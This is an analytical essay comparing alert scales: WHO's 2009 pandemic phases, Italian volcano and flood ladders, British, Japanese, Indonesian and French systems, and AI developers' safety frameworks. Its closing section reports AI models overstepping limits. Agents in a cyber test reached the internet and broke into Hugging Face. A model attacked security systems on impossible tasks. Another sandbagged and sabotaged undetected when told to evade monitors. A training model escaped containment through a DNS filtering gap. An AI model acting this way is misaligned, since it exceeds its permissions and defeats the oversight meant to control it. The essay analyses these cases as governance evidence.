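WHO began using numbered pandemic phases in 1999. It revised them in 2005, partly to link each change of phase more directly to a change in response. It revised them again in April 2009, the month Mexico reported an outbreak of a new H1N1 influenza virus.

WHO's six pandemic phases in 2009 tracked where a new virus was and how it was spreading, but not how ill it made people. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses in animals and limited human infections. In phase 4, the virus spread between people well enough to cause community-wide outbreaks. Phase 5 required such spread in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions, and phase 6, a pandemic, required it in another region as well.

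WHO's guidance presents its pandemic phases as both descriptions and calls for action. The guidance, which FluTrackers' *The WHO pandemic phases* reproduces, says that WHO based the phases on "observable phenomena" and that phases 4 to 6 "clearly signal the need for response and mitigation efforts". WHO moved to phase 5 on 29 April 2009. According to *Why do I need it?*, a study of Australian attitudes to the H1N1 vaccine, phase 5 was "a strong signal that a pandemic is imminent" and that little time remained to finish organising the response. That definition combined a claim that could be false with a message to governments to hurry.

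### What phase 6 set off

Some governments had signed contracts years earlier that reserved vaccine and depended on WHO declaring a pandemic. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that a declaration would oblige GlaxoSmithKline to fulfil contracts with Britain, Belgium and France, and would probably lead more countries to activate their pandemic plans. WHO declared phase 6 (a pandemic) on 11 June 2009. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes how a market for the vaccine appeared at once and a few manufacturers raced to supply it.

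Such a trigger made sense because large amounts of vaccine could take up to six months to make. A government that waited to see how deadly the virus was might get its doses after the worst had passed. The drawback was that it committed public money based on where the virus had spread, however mild or severe the illness was.

On the day WHO declared phase 6, its *What is phase 6?* (2009) called the pandemic's severity "moderate", because most patients recovered without medical care. The next day Shin Young-soo, WHO's director for the Western Pacific, said in a WHO press release (2009) that phase 6 showed how far the virus had spread and was "not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous".

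Many national plans assumed something much worse. Planners had spent a decade worrying about H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between them. H1N1 spread easily but killed a far smaller share of the people it infected. According to *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, the plans helped with coordination, but officials eventually set them aside because the plans required action suited to a severe crisis. Australia, for example, adopted a newly written "protect" phase on 17 June that focused on the people most at risk.

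Before the declaration, Scrip's *When is a pandemic not a pandemic?* reported that some member states wanted WHO to change its criteria for a pandemic. They had a point, because severity matters to almost every decision a health ministry makes. But changing a definition during an outbreak because of what the existing one would trigger lets the consequences of an estimate influence the estimate itself. WHO kept its criteria and declared phase 6 after documenting spread between people in at least three countries across two regions, so the published rule can explain the timing.

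### The argument over severity

Critics later accused WHO of removing severity from its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one. WHO denied this (IP-Watch, *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response*, 2010). An outside committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, investigated. Its report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (WHO, 2011), found no evidence of malfeasance. The official definition had depended only on spread, but a page on WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and WHO changed its online documents without notice or explanation. The committee thought this had invited suspicion, as had WHO's decision to keep its emergency advisers' names secret.

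The committee also called the phases "needlessly complex", because there were more phases than distinct responses, and judged them better suited to planning than to managing an outbreak. It criticised WHO for having no consistent, measurable way to describe severity, but conceded that severity is hard to characterise.

A separate severity scale would not have helped much in June 2009. Even with perfect scales, a cautious health minister might have bought just as much vaccine. *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*, a modelling study, points out that when many countries were deciding how much to buy, the highest plausible death rates were still close to those of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. Better estimates came only in late August, after the southern winter.

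### WHO's scales since 2009

WHO's 2013 interim guidance on pandemic influenza replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global spread of a new influenza virus, taking account of the illness it causes, and WHO explicitly uncoupled them from national action. Each country is supposed to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment, so a country with no cases and one with full hospitals can respond differently during the same global phase. WHO's *Guidance for pandemic preparedness* also asks countries to plan for several scenarios, because nobody can know a pandemic's severity in advance.

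Separately from the phases, WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting outside experts. This power comes from the International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds nearly every country. The first declaration was for H1N1, and WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* page dates it from 25 April 2009 to 10 August 2010. For years the regulations had only this level of emergency. In 2024 governments agreed to add a higher one, the "pandemic emergency". The amended rules took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

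A pandemic emergency must involve a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or at high risk of doing all of these. This definition includes severity, which phase 6 did not, so the 2009 pandemic might not have qualified.

Both tiers still combine an estimate with a response. An event counts as an ordinary international emergency only if it may "require a coordinated international response", and as a pandemic emergency only if it requires a stronger one. But the Director-General issues non-binding recommendations suited to the particular outbreak, rather than a fixed list of measures for each tier.

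### Four ways to fail

The two histories contain at least four different failures.

| Failure | What happens | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Bent estimates | Officials choose a level for what it will set off | The lowering of February 2003 |
| Levels read as orders | A finding about the danger commits people to act | Phase 6 and the vaccine contracts |
| Responses unsuited to local danger | One level asks too much of some places or too little of others | Rural towns at orange |
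| Levels that can't come down | A temporary warning becomes permanent | Yellow for the nation, orange for airlines |

People also distort estimates on scales that prescribe nothing, as when scientists at Long Valley were thinking about a ski race. A combined scale makes the temptation worse because everyone knows in advance what the next level will trigger. The directive listed closing public facilities under red, which the anonymous official wanted to avoid. The Hajj could be an innocent explanation for the change, so the case is suggestive rather than proven.

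Governments chose phase 6 as the trigger for their vaccine contracts, and nobody misread the scale. The governments could have added a test of severity, though that might have delayed the doses. People can also read advice into a scale that contains none, as tour operators did at Whakaari.

Putting the threat estimate and the readiness posture on one scale was probably the lesser cause of responses that didn't fit the local danger. The 2002 directive already allowed alerts for a single region or industry, but officials issued none until August 2004. Issuing them earlier would have spared rural towns much of the expense. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the main causes were plans written for a different virus and a lack of knowledge about the new one.

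A level that only estimates the threat could also get stuck, because analysts fear blame too. The directive gave no criteria for any colour, so no one could show that the conditions for yellow had ended. The risk may also really have been "significant" for nine years. Phase 6 lasted 14 months, but it measured spread, and the virus was still spreading for much of that period.

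## Two linked scales and deliberately combined ones

Officials who separate the estimate from the posture still have to connect the two. Otherwise scientists can raise a level while schools, hospitals and police wait to be told what it means for them. Italy and Britain both publish two ladders and link them by rules, though one country's rules are looser than the other's. Japan, Indonesia and France have each deliberately kept a single combined ladder.

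### One volcano, two ladders

The Phlegraean Fields, or Campi Flegrei, lie on the western edge of Naples and last erupted in 1538. According to the Civil Protection Department's *Phlegraean Fields* page, the ground has risen more than 1.5 metres since 2005, and earthquakes have reached magnitude 4.6. About 500,000 people live in the "red zone", which avalanches of hot gas and ash could reach.

On 30 October 2025 the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, the national emergency agency, signed a decree with new alert levels for the Phlegraean Fields volcano. The department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) lists the expected signs for each state of the volcano, describes the probability of eruption in words, and gives an expected duration. A second ladder, of operational phases, covers what the authorities do.

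| Colour | State of the volcano | Probability of eruption | Expected duration | Phase of the same rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Quiescent | Very low | Not definable | Ordinary activity |
| Yellow | Low unrest | Low | Not definable | Attention, phase 1 |
| Yellow | Medium unrest | Medium-low | Not definable | Attention, phase 2 |
| Orange | High unrest | Medium | Weeks, months or years | Pre-alarm, phase 1 |
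| Orange | Very high unrest | Medium-high | Weeks, months or years | Pre-alarm, phase 2 |
| Red | Pre-eruptive | Very high | Hours or days | Alarm |

The phases include specific orders, which the Civil Protection Department lists in its *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025). In the first pre-alarm phase, the government declares a national state of emergency, and the authorities empty hospitals and prisons in the red zone and restrict tourism and mass events. In the alarm phase, everyone in the red zone has to leave.

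The Civil Protection Department declares the colour, working closely with the Campania region, after hearing from the scientific centres that monitor the volcano and consulting a national commission of experts. But the Prime Minister declares the pre-alarm and alarm phases, as the department's *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields* explains. So orange or red does not by itself start the phase beside it in the table. In a national exercise that the Civil Protection Department (2019) described, officials first moved the volcano to red, and the Prime Minister then declared the alarm, which started the evacuation plan.

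This arrangement separates the roles less strictly than Britain does with its terrorism levels. The scientists advise, but the emergency agency that declares the estimate also has to run much of the response. The probabilities also have no percentages or time period, so a hotel owner in Pozzuoli can't compare "medium-low" with a cost-loss ratio.

The split within yellow and orange does add information. The volcano went to yellow in 2012, and the unrest has grown a good deal since, especially from 2023. Under the old scheme, the department could show this only by going to orange. When the decree came into force, the department declared yellow with "medium unrest" and the second attention phase, which brings more monitoring, training and exercises.

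### Seventy-two hours

The plan allows 72 hours to evacuate the red zone. People have 12 hours to prepare while police set up traffic controls, then 48 hours to leave. The last 12 hours are a safety margin, during which the emergency workers also leave. But the red level is expected to last only hours or days, and the table lists the uncertainty of that duration as low.

After the Prime Minister declares the alarm, preparation takes 12 hours and departures take the next 48. If everybody is still at home when the alarm is declared and people then leave at a steady rate, about 375,000 people will still be in the red zone after 24 hours and about 250,000 after 36 hours, should the volcano erupt then. The numbers should be lower if a pre-alarm has come first, since hospitals will be empty and residents who leave early can get a state grant for housing.

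Waiting for red is therefore safe only if red lasts at least three days and the Prime Minister declares the alarm almost at once. To be sure of 72 hours, the government would have to start the alarm phase while the volcano was still at orange. That could be a very expensive mistake, because orange may last for years. During crises in 1970–72 and 1982–84 the ground rose more than three metres in total, and the authorities moved people out of Pozzuoli's historic centre, but no eruption followed.

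Two ladders at least let officials state this choice. The department can say the volcano is in "very high unrest" but not yet pre-eruptive, while the Prime Minister says people should leave anyway. If the Prime Minister always waits for red, the two ladders work as one and this advantage is lost. Scientists might then feel pressure to recommend red early to gain time, and red would no longer match its definition in the table.

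Neither choice helps if the alert level skips orange. The table describes a gradual build-up, but the annex to the decree, the Civil Protection Department's *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività* (2025), warns that the level may have to go straight to red from any other level.

Japan's heavy-rain warnings allow for lead time by putting the main action below the top level. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *JMA Information on Disaster Risk Reduction* tells residents to evacuate before the agency issues level 5. At level 5, the instruction is to take emergency safety measures.

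### A minimum response for each colour

For floods, landslides and storms, Italy has a more explicit rule for linking the ladders. The Civil Protection Department's *Indicazioni per l'omogeneizzazione dei messaggi del Sistema di allertamento nazionale* (2016) sets minimum phases for alerts, though it says the alert does not automatically determine the phase. A yellow or orange alert requires at least the attention phase, and a red one at least pre-alarm. No colour requires the alarm phase, which officials declare on their own judgement or when an event strikes without warning.

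Above the minimum, regions and towns decide for themselves. They are supposed to consider the forecast, its probability, how much time is left and what their own services can cope with. In the invented valley, Millford could go to pre-alarm on an orange alert because its volunteers need twelve hours, while Eastbank stayed at attention, but neither could ignore the alert. The Comune di Brescia's *Le fasi operative* (2025) gives the same rule and adds that each administration adjusts its phase to the trouble spots on its own territory.

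A town can also start the attention phase without an alert, and an authority can depart from the guidance if it gives written reasons. Going back down takes a formal decision too, so a phase doesn't lapse by itself.

However, the minimum is low for orange, whose description includes danger to people and possible deaths. In the attention phase, a town mostly checks things such as whether its volunteers are available and its emergency staff can be reached. A mayor could comply fully with the rule on an orange day without doing anything that would keep people out of a flooded underpass.

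### Britain's fixed pairing

Britain uses a table to link its five threat levels to three response levels. Low and moderate go with "normal", substantial and severe with "heightened", and critical with "exceptional".

On 30 April 2026 JTAC raised the national threat level from substantial to severe. ProtectUK (2026) said the change followed a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, but also reflected a threat from individuals and small groups that had been rising for some time. The response level for buildings stayed at heightened, which corresponds to both substantial and severe. The threat level was still severe in September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

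Although the response level stayed the same, ProtectUK advised businesses to review their security plans and consider extra precautions, based on their own weak points and the risk they were willing to accept. "Heightened" covers a range of measures, so a site can add some without changing level. But this was only advice, and ProtectUK says that sites should keep their measures secret so that terrorists can't plan around them. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the April rise in the threat level led a particular stadium to add any guards.

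The pairing probably makes the analysts' job easier. They could raise the threat level from substantial to severe without moving any building to a new response level, so they had less reason to worry about the consequences than the American officials who wanted to avoid red in 2003. Going from severe to critical is harder because it brings in the "exceptional" response, with maximum security measures, and ProtectUK describes only the heightened measures as sustainable.

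### Japan's volcano levels

Critics of separate ladders can cite Japan, where most volcano levels are named after an action. The Japan National Tourism Organization's *Volcanic Warning / Eruption Alert* page gives the English names.

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 5 | Evacuate |
| 4 | Evacuation of the elderly, etc. |
| 3 | Do not approach the volcano |
| 2 | Do not approach the crater |

The Japan Meteorological Agency introduced the scheme in 2007 and had extended it to 49 volcanoes by March 2025. Each volcano has a council of local governments, agency staff and volcanologists. Long before a crisis, the council agrees on likely eruptions, hazard maps, and which areas to evacuate and when. The agency publishes its criteria for each volcano, and its monitoring officials apply them in a crisis. Local governments then carry out the evacuations.

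This fits a national scale to local conditions. "Do not approach the crater" means the same thing everywhere, but the area each level covers depends on where the houses and hiking trails are. A modest eruption next to a town can get a higher level than the same eruption on an empty mountain. New Zealand's scientists rejected a risk scale partly because it was hard to work out who was exposed, whereas Japan's councils work that out in advance.

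The criteria also show how an instruction can affect an estimate without anyone distorting the estimate during an event. Suppose a volcano has had three small eruptions, and the busiest day before each had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. To be cautious, the agency would set the boundary for level 2 at 30 earthquakes a day, even if the volcano had once had 40 in a day without erupting. The agency would be accepting some false alarms, but it would do so openly and before it knew when they would happen.

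Takagi and Yamasato's *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* reviews how the levels performed from December 2007 to March 2025. Of the 69 periods of unrest it covers, 14 had a warning before an eruption, 45 had a warning but no eruption, and 10 had an eruption before any warning. So about a quarter of the warnings (14 of 59) were followed by an eruption, and more than half of the eruptive periods (14 of 24) had a warning first.

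Takagi and Yamasato divide the 14 successes by all 69 periods to get a score of 0.20, which they call consistent with the 19 per cent that Winson and colleagues found worldwide. But the worldwide figure is a share of eruptions and leaves out false alarms. The closer Japanese equivalent is 14 out of 24, or 58 per cent, which makes Japan's record look better than Takagi and Yamasato suggest, although the two datasets cover different volcanoes and count eruptions differently.

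It is still weak evidence for combining an estimate with an instruction, because the figures don't show whether people obeyed or whether a separate threat scale would have done worse. Most of the instructions were also easy to follow. The agency issued level 2 on 95 occasions and level 3 on 37, but levels 4 and 5 on only two each. A false alarm at level 2 closes a path near a crater, so a low success rate is tolerable. Four cases are too few to judge how well the scale works when a town has to evacuate.

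The worst failure came at the lowest level, when Mount Ontake erupted at level 1 in September 2014 and killed 63 people. There had been some unrest, but it was weaker than before the previous eruption, in 2007, so the agency did not raise the level. Japan's level 1 has no subdivisions and covers everything from a quiet volcano to a restless one that doesn't yet seem about to erupt. Because the levels are named after actions, unrest that doesn't justify closing anything gets no level of its own. The agency could have shown the unrest at Ontake on a separate estimate scale without closing the crater. Hikers might still have gone, since tours of Whakaari continued at level 2.

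Takagi and Yamasato argue that Japan has largely solved the problem Fearnley and Beaven found in the United States, where users needed phone calls and meetings to work out what a level meant for them. The advance agreements are a good reason to believe this, but Takagi works for the agency, and the argument isn't based on a survey of users.

### Indonesia and France

Indonesia has four volcano alert levels. The three above normal are named for the state people should be in, *waspada* (be vigilant), *siaga* (stand ready) and *awas* (look out). The national observatory chooses the level mainly based on the volcano's activity, and usually announces it with a recommendation to stay a certain distance from the crater.

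That distance can change while the level stays the same. On 25 October 2010 the observatory raised Merapi, in central Java, to the top level and recommended evacuating everyone within 10 kilometres. The volcano erupted the next day. As the eruption grew, the observatory extended the zone to 15 kilometres and then to 20, though it had no higher level to use. The level alerted people, but they needed the distance to know whether to leave. More than 300 people died, but Surono and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the warnings had saved 10,000 to 20,000 lives.

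France's Vigipirate plan is closer to a pure posture scale. The Prime Minister chooses the level, which determines security measures such as bag searches and soldiers at stations. Since December 2016 the levels have been "vigilance", "reinforced security – risk of attack" and "attack emergency". The middle level's name combines a posture ("reinforced security") with an estimate ("risk of attack"), but France does not publish a separate threat level, so the public can't check whether the posture matches the estimated threat.

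The French government can justify "reinforced security" as a precaution without claiming to know of a plot, which American officials could not easily do with orange. But a level that announces a response plan can still stay in place for years. The earlier colour-coded version of Vigipirate went to red after the London bombings of July 2005 and stayed there, apart from a brief regional rise to scarlet in 2012, until the government abolished the colours in 2014.

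### Comparing the designs

| | Italy's volcano ladders | Britain's pairing | Japan's volcano levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower: the Prime Minister must decide after the colour changes | Fast for the label, slower for the measures | Fast: officials apply preset criteria |
| Clarity | People must learn a colour, a state and a phase | The threat is clear, but the measures are secret | The name is the instruction |
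| Accountability | A named authority for the colour and for each higher phase | Clear for the threat, weak for what sites do | Published criteria, but one decision covers both jobs |
| Local fit | Good, since the plan is for one volcano | Each site picks its measures | Each volcano has its own criteria and zones |
| Risk that nobody acts | The Prime Minister may hesitate | Sites may ignore the advice | Lower, if local governments keep to the plan |

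Much of Japan's advantage comes from its years of meetings, which Italy or Britain could also hold while keeping two ladders. The American colour code had one ladder but no such preparation, and few people knew what to do at orange.

Accountability is harder with a single ladder. If a Japanese town evacuates unnecessarily, the agency may have misjudged the volcano, or the council may have chosen too cautious a boundary. Published criteria help to distinguish the two, but someone has to investigate. In Italy, the record would show both what the department said about the volcano and what the Prime Minister decided to do.

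### Choosing the link

Linking the scales automatically saves time but means setting the threshold for acting beforehand. Operators of an American reactor must promptly phone the authorities once they declare an emergency class, which is sensible because a call costs almost nothing. Officials still decide whether to evacuate. Other systems could likewise make cheap, reversible steps automatic and require a decision for expensive ones.

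If a response starts only when someone orders it, that person can delay it by doing nothing. One remedy is to make the response start by default. Italy, for example, could have the alarm phase start two hours after the alert level turns red unless the Prime Minister stops it. The Prime Minister would keep the final say, but would have to answer for refusing instead of only for delaying. Evacuating half a million people by default might be too risky if the red alert turned out to be a mistake, so the default makes most sense where people can return home quickly.

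The two ladders don't need the same number of levels. An estimate needs enough levels to record differences that scientists can detect and somebody can use. A posture needs one level for each distinct set of preparations, and Britain has only three such sets. Using the same number for both, as Italy does for the volcano, makes the ladders easier to learn, but it also encourages people to treat each state as an order to start the matching phase.

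A rule about overrides should specify who may depart from the link, in which direction, and whether they must explain themselves. Under Italy's flood rules, a town can go above the minimum on its own assessment but must give written reasons for departing from the guidance. It is reasonable to make the first easier than the second when inaction could kill people. Whoever overrides the link should change only the posture. A mayor who thinks an evacuation is too expensive can refuse to order it, but the hydrologists should leave the river's threat level at orange.

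Lowering the level needs its own rule, because a level that changes with every fluctuation in the data soon becomes useless. At Asama, a volcano in central Japan, the agency waits about a month after the last reading that would justify level 2 before it returns to level 1. Asama erupted at level 1 on 7 August 2019. The agency then raised the level, and the volcano was at level 2 when it erupted again on 25 August. Takagi and Yamasato applied newer criteria to the old data and found that the agency would have gone to level 2 about three days before the first eruption. The waiting period alone would then have kept the volcano at level 2 until the second. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they had tuned the criteria to detect those same two eruptions.

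Because of the waiting period, level 2 on a single ladder can mean either that Asama is restless now or that it was restless three weeks ago. Of the 3,933 days when the island volcano Satsuma-Iojima had a warning, an eruption or both, only 6 had both. Takagi and Yamasato suspect that officials are too slow to lift warnings at volcanoes that seldom erupt. With two ladders, scientists could lower the estimate as soon as the readings improved, and officials could keep a path closed for another month without implying that the volcano was still restless.

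### When to combine

A single ladder is better when everyone who hears it should do the same thing, the action is a small burden or extremely urgent, and the people who must act have helped to choose the boundaries. Hikers on a Japanese volcano, for example, gain little from knowing that the chance of an eruption is 2 per cent rather than 4 if the council has already decided that either figure is enough to close the crater.

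The criteria also need to be specific enough that officials can apply them without debating them again each time. Officials can write such criteria for earthquake counts or failed generators, but usually not for intelligence about a terrorist plot.

Two ladders are safer if the action is expensive and users have different thresholds, with a minimum response for each level of the estimate and a named person who must decide on anything more. Evacuating the Phlegraean Fields is one such action. Even there, the authorities could attach a single instruction for one group to a particular level, such as keeping tourists away from steaming vents, without using that level to decide when half a million people should leave.

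## What AI companies' safety levels measure and require

Several AI companies publish policies that link what their models can do to the precautions the companies will take. On paper, capabilities and precautions form linked scales, like Italy's volcano ladders. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer thinks stronger safeguards are necessary, and developers estimate whether a model has reached it. The safeguards are a posture. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a common rule that a company will halt development if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready.

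Unlike a volcano observatory, an AI company creates the danger it estimates, pays for the precautions and earns money from the product.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It modelled the policy's "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which are sets of precautions such as airlocks and protective suits. Biologists classify the microbes themselves on a separate scale of risk groups.

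Anthropic at first used its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to describe both how dangerous a model was and what safeguards it had. In the original policy, the levels were the required safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it also used ASL-2 and ASL-3 to classify AI systems by how dangerous they were. "An ASL-3 model" could therefore mean a model with that level of danger or one with that level of safeguards.

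Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, separated a model's capabilities from the safeguards they require. A model that reaches certain Capability Thresholds must meet the ASL-3 standard for security, deployment, or both (Anthropic, 2026). The security standard protects the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and one planned control was to prevent anyone from accessing them alone. The deployment standard is meant to prevent misuse, and its planned measures included automatic filters that check requests and replies while the model is still writing.

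For the policy to work, Anthropic also had to detect a dangerous ability early enough to prepare for it. The first version required tests every three months, with a margin so that they would give warning well before a model reached the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that, in one domain, it had relied on rough predictions for the margin because its methods couldn't give confident ones. The new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This was a reasonable tradeoff when models improved slowly, but if progress accelerates, a model can change much more in six months.

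### ASL-3 without a finding

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, and that it was activating the safeguards as a precaution. It had not found that Opus 4 could provide such help.

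Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with ASL-2 safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or with ASL-3 safeguards if it had crossed one. Tests had not shown either that Opus 4 was far enough away or that it had crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated the model as if it had crossed one, so it raised its level of readiness before it had determined that the model's abilities required it.

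Anthropic had separate terms for precautions and findings, so it could easily and openly explain that it was taking a precaution without having made a finding. Michael Chertoff did not have separate terms when he put American public transport at orange in 2005.

A posture can also change while its name stays the same. In late May, eight days before the release, Anthropic slightly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

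### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research and development into two. A model reaches the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It reaches the higher one if it can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", which is roughly the improvement in models from computing power and better methods combined.

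Once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to set out the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6, because it had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. As with ASL-3, it took this precaution without first finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

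Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work. Unlike a threshold, which grades a hazard, a Risk Report can also account for safeguards. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

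The rewrite also loosened the link between estimate and posture. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development even if the policy didn't require it. Unlike a company with a duty to pause, one that is merely free to pause doesn't have to explain itself if it carries on.

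The April update also clarified the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic had described as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers had pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. Anthropic meant the first. If AI doubled each researcher's output, but a fixed supply of computers for experiments meant that models improved only 1.3 times as fast, the company would have crossed the threshold on the second reading but be well short of it on the first.

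### OpenAI's High and Critical

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It covers three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) and has two levels for each, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

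OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels describe what a model can do. OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough, and it has no published scale for that judgement. Under its framework, OpenAI can also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the requirements for a model could change while its ability, and therefore its level, stayed the same.

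OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman "research-scientist" agent or by AI producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second a lagging indicator. It is close to a severity scale, because a model would meet it only after progress had run at five times the 2024 speed for months.

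The first indicator could give earlier warning, but it is vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* says that OpenAI never defined how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It adds that self-improvement was the only one of the three categories in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 that no outside body had evaluated. It proposes that independent evaluators decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Britain's terrorism analysts also work for the organization that must respond to their assessments, the government, but raising the threat level doesn't stop it from launching a product, as it could at an AI company.

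In November 2026, OpenAI nevertheless announced a finding it had reason to avoid: GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. It said the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not meet the threshold. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for admitting this but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

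### How Astra became Critical

When OpenAI rewrote the framework in 2025, it had not worked out how to respond to a Critical model, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted at the time. It was supposed to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In the summer of 2026, it had to work out a response quickly.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. But a model is Critical only if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new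 kinds of attack on such targets from a single high-level goal. One break-in doesn't show whether a model can do this in many systems.

OpenAI acted immediately, before settling the question. It stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. Test results for a new model, Astra, then also raised the estimate.

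| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's estimate of Astra's cyber ability | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No announced change | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards good enough for release |
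| 3 September | Critical | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the second from its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which required it to pause development under its framework. OpenAI said that day only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. That wording left OpenAI more room to decide what to pause than a firm finding, which would have triggered the duty to pause.

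OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the finding of 1 September. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

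These tests measured what Astra could do, not what it tended to do. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56 per cent of cases. Astra never did, even though it was the more capable model and had the higher level. Someone estimating the risk would want both results, but the level reflects only the capability tests.

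OpenAI eased its posture on 28 August and raised its estimate four days later. The two moves are consistent because it had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. Fukushima's rating also went up after the worst was over. But OpenAI published what Critical safeguards must achieve on the same day that it declared a model Critical, whereas reactor operators write and rehearse the response to each emergency class years in advance. A company that specifies its response while a finished product awaits release will be tempted to choose one it can already carry out.

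The safeguards are also weaker than the level suggests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists misuse better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected.

### The September pause

OpenAI's next pause followed a failure of those safeguards. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model was training on questions that it was supposed to answer by searching only a stored, offline copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help.

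In September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had said that teams were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. That default is sensible because it has teams stop when they are in doubt, but the September run continued well past 30 minutes.

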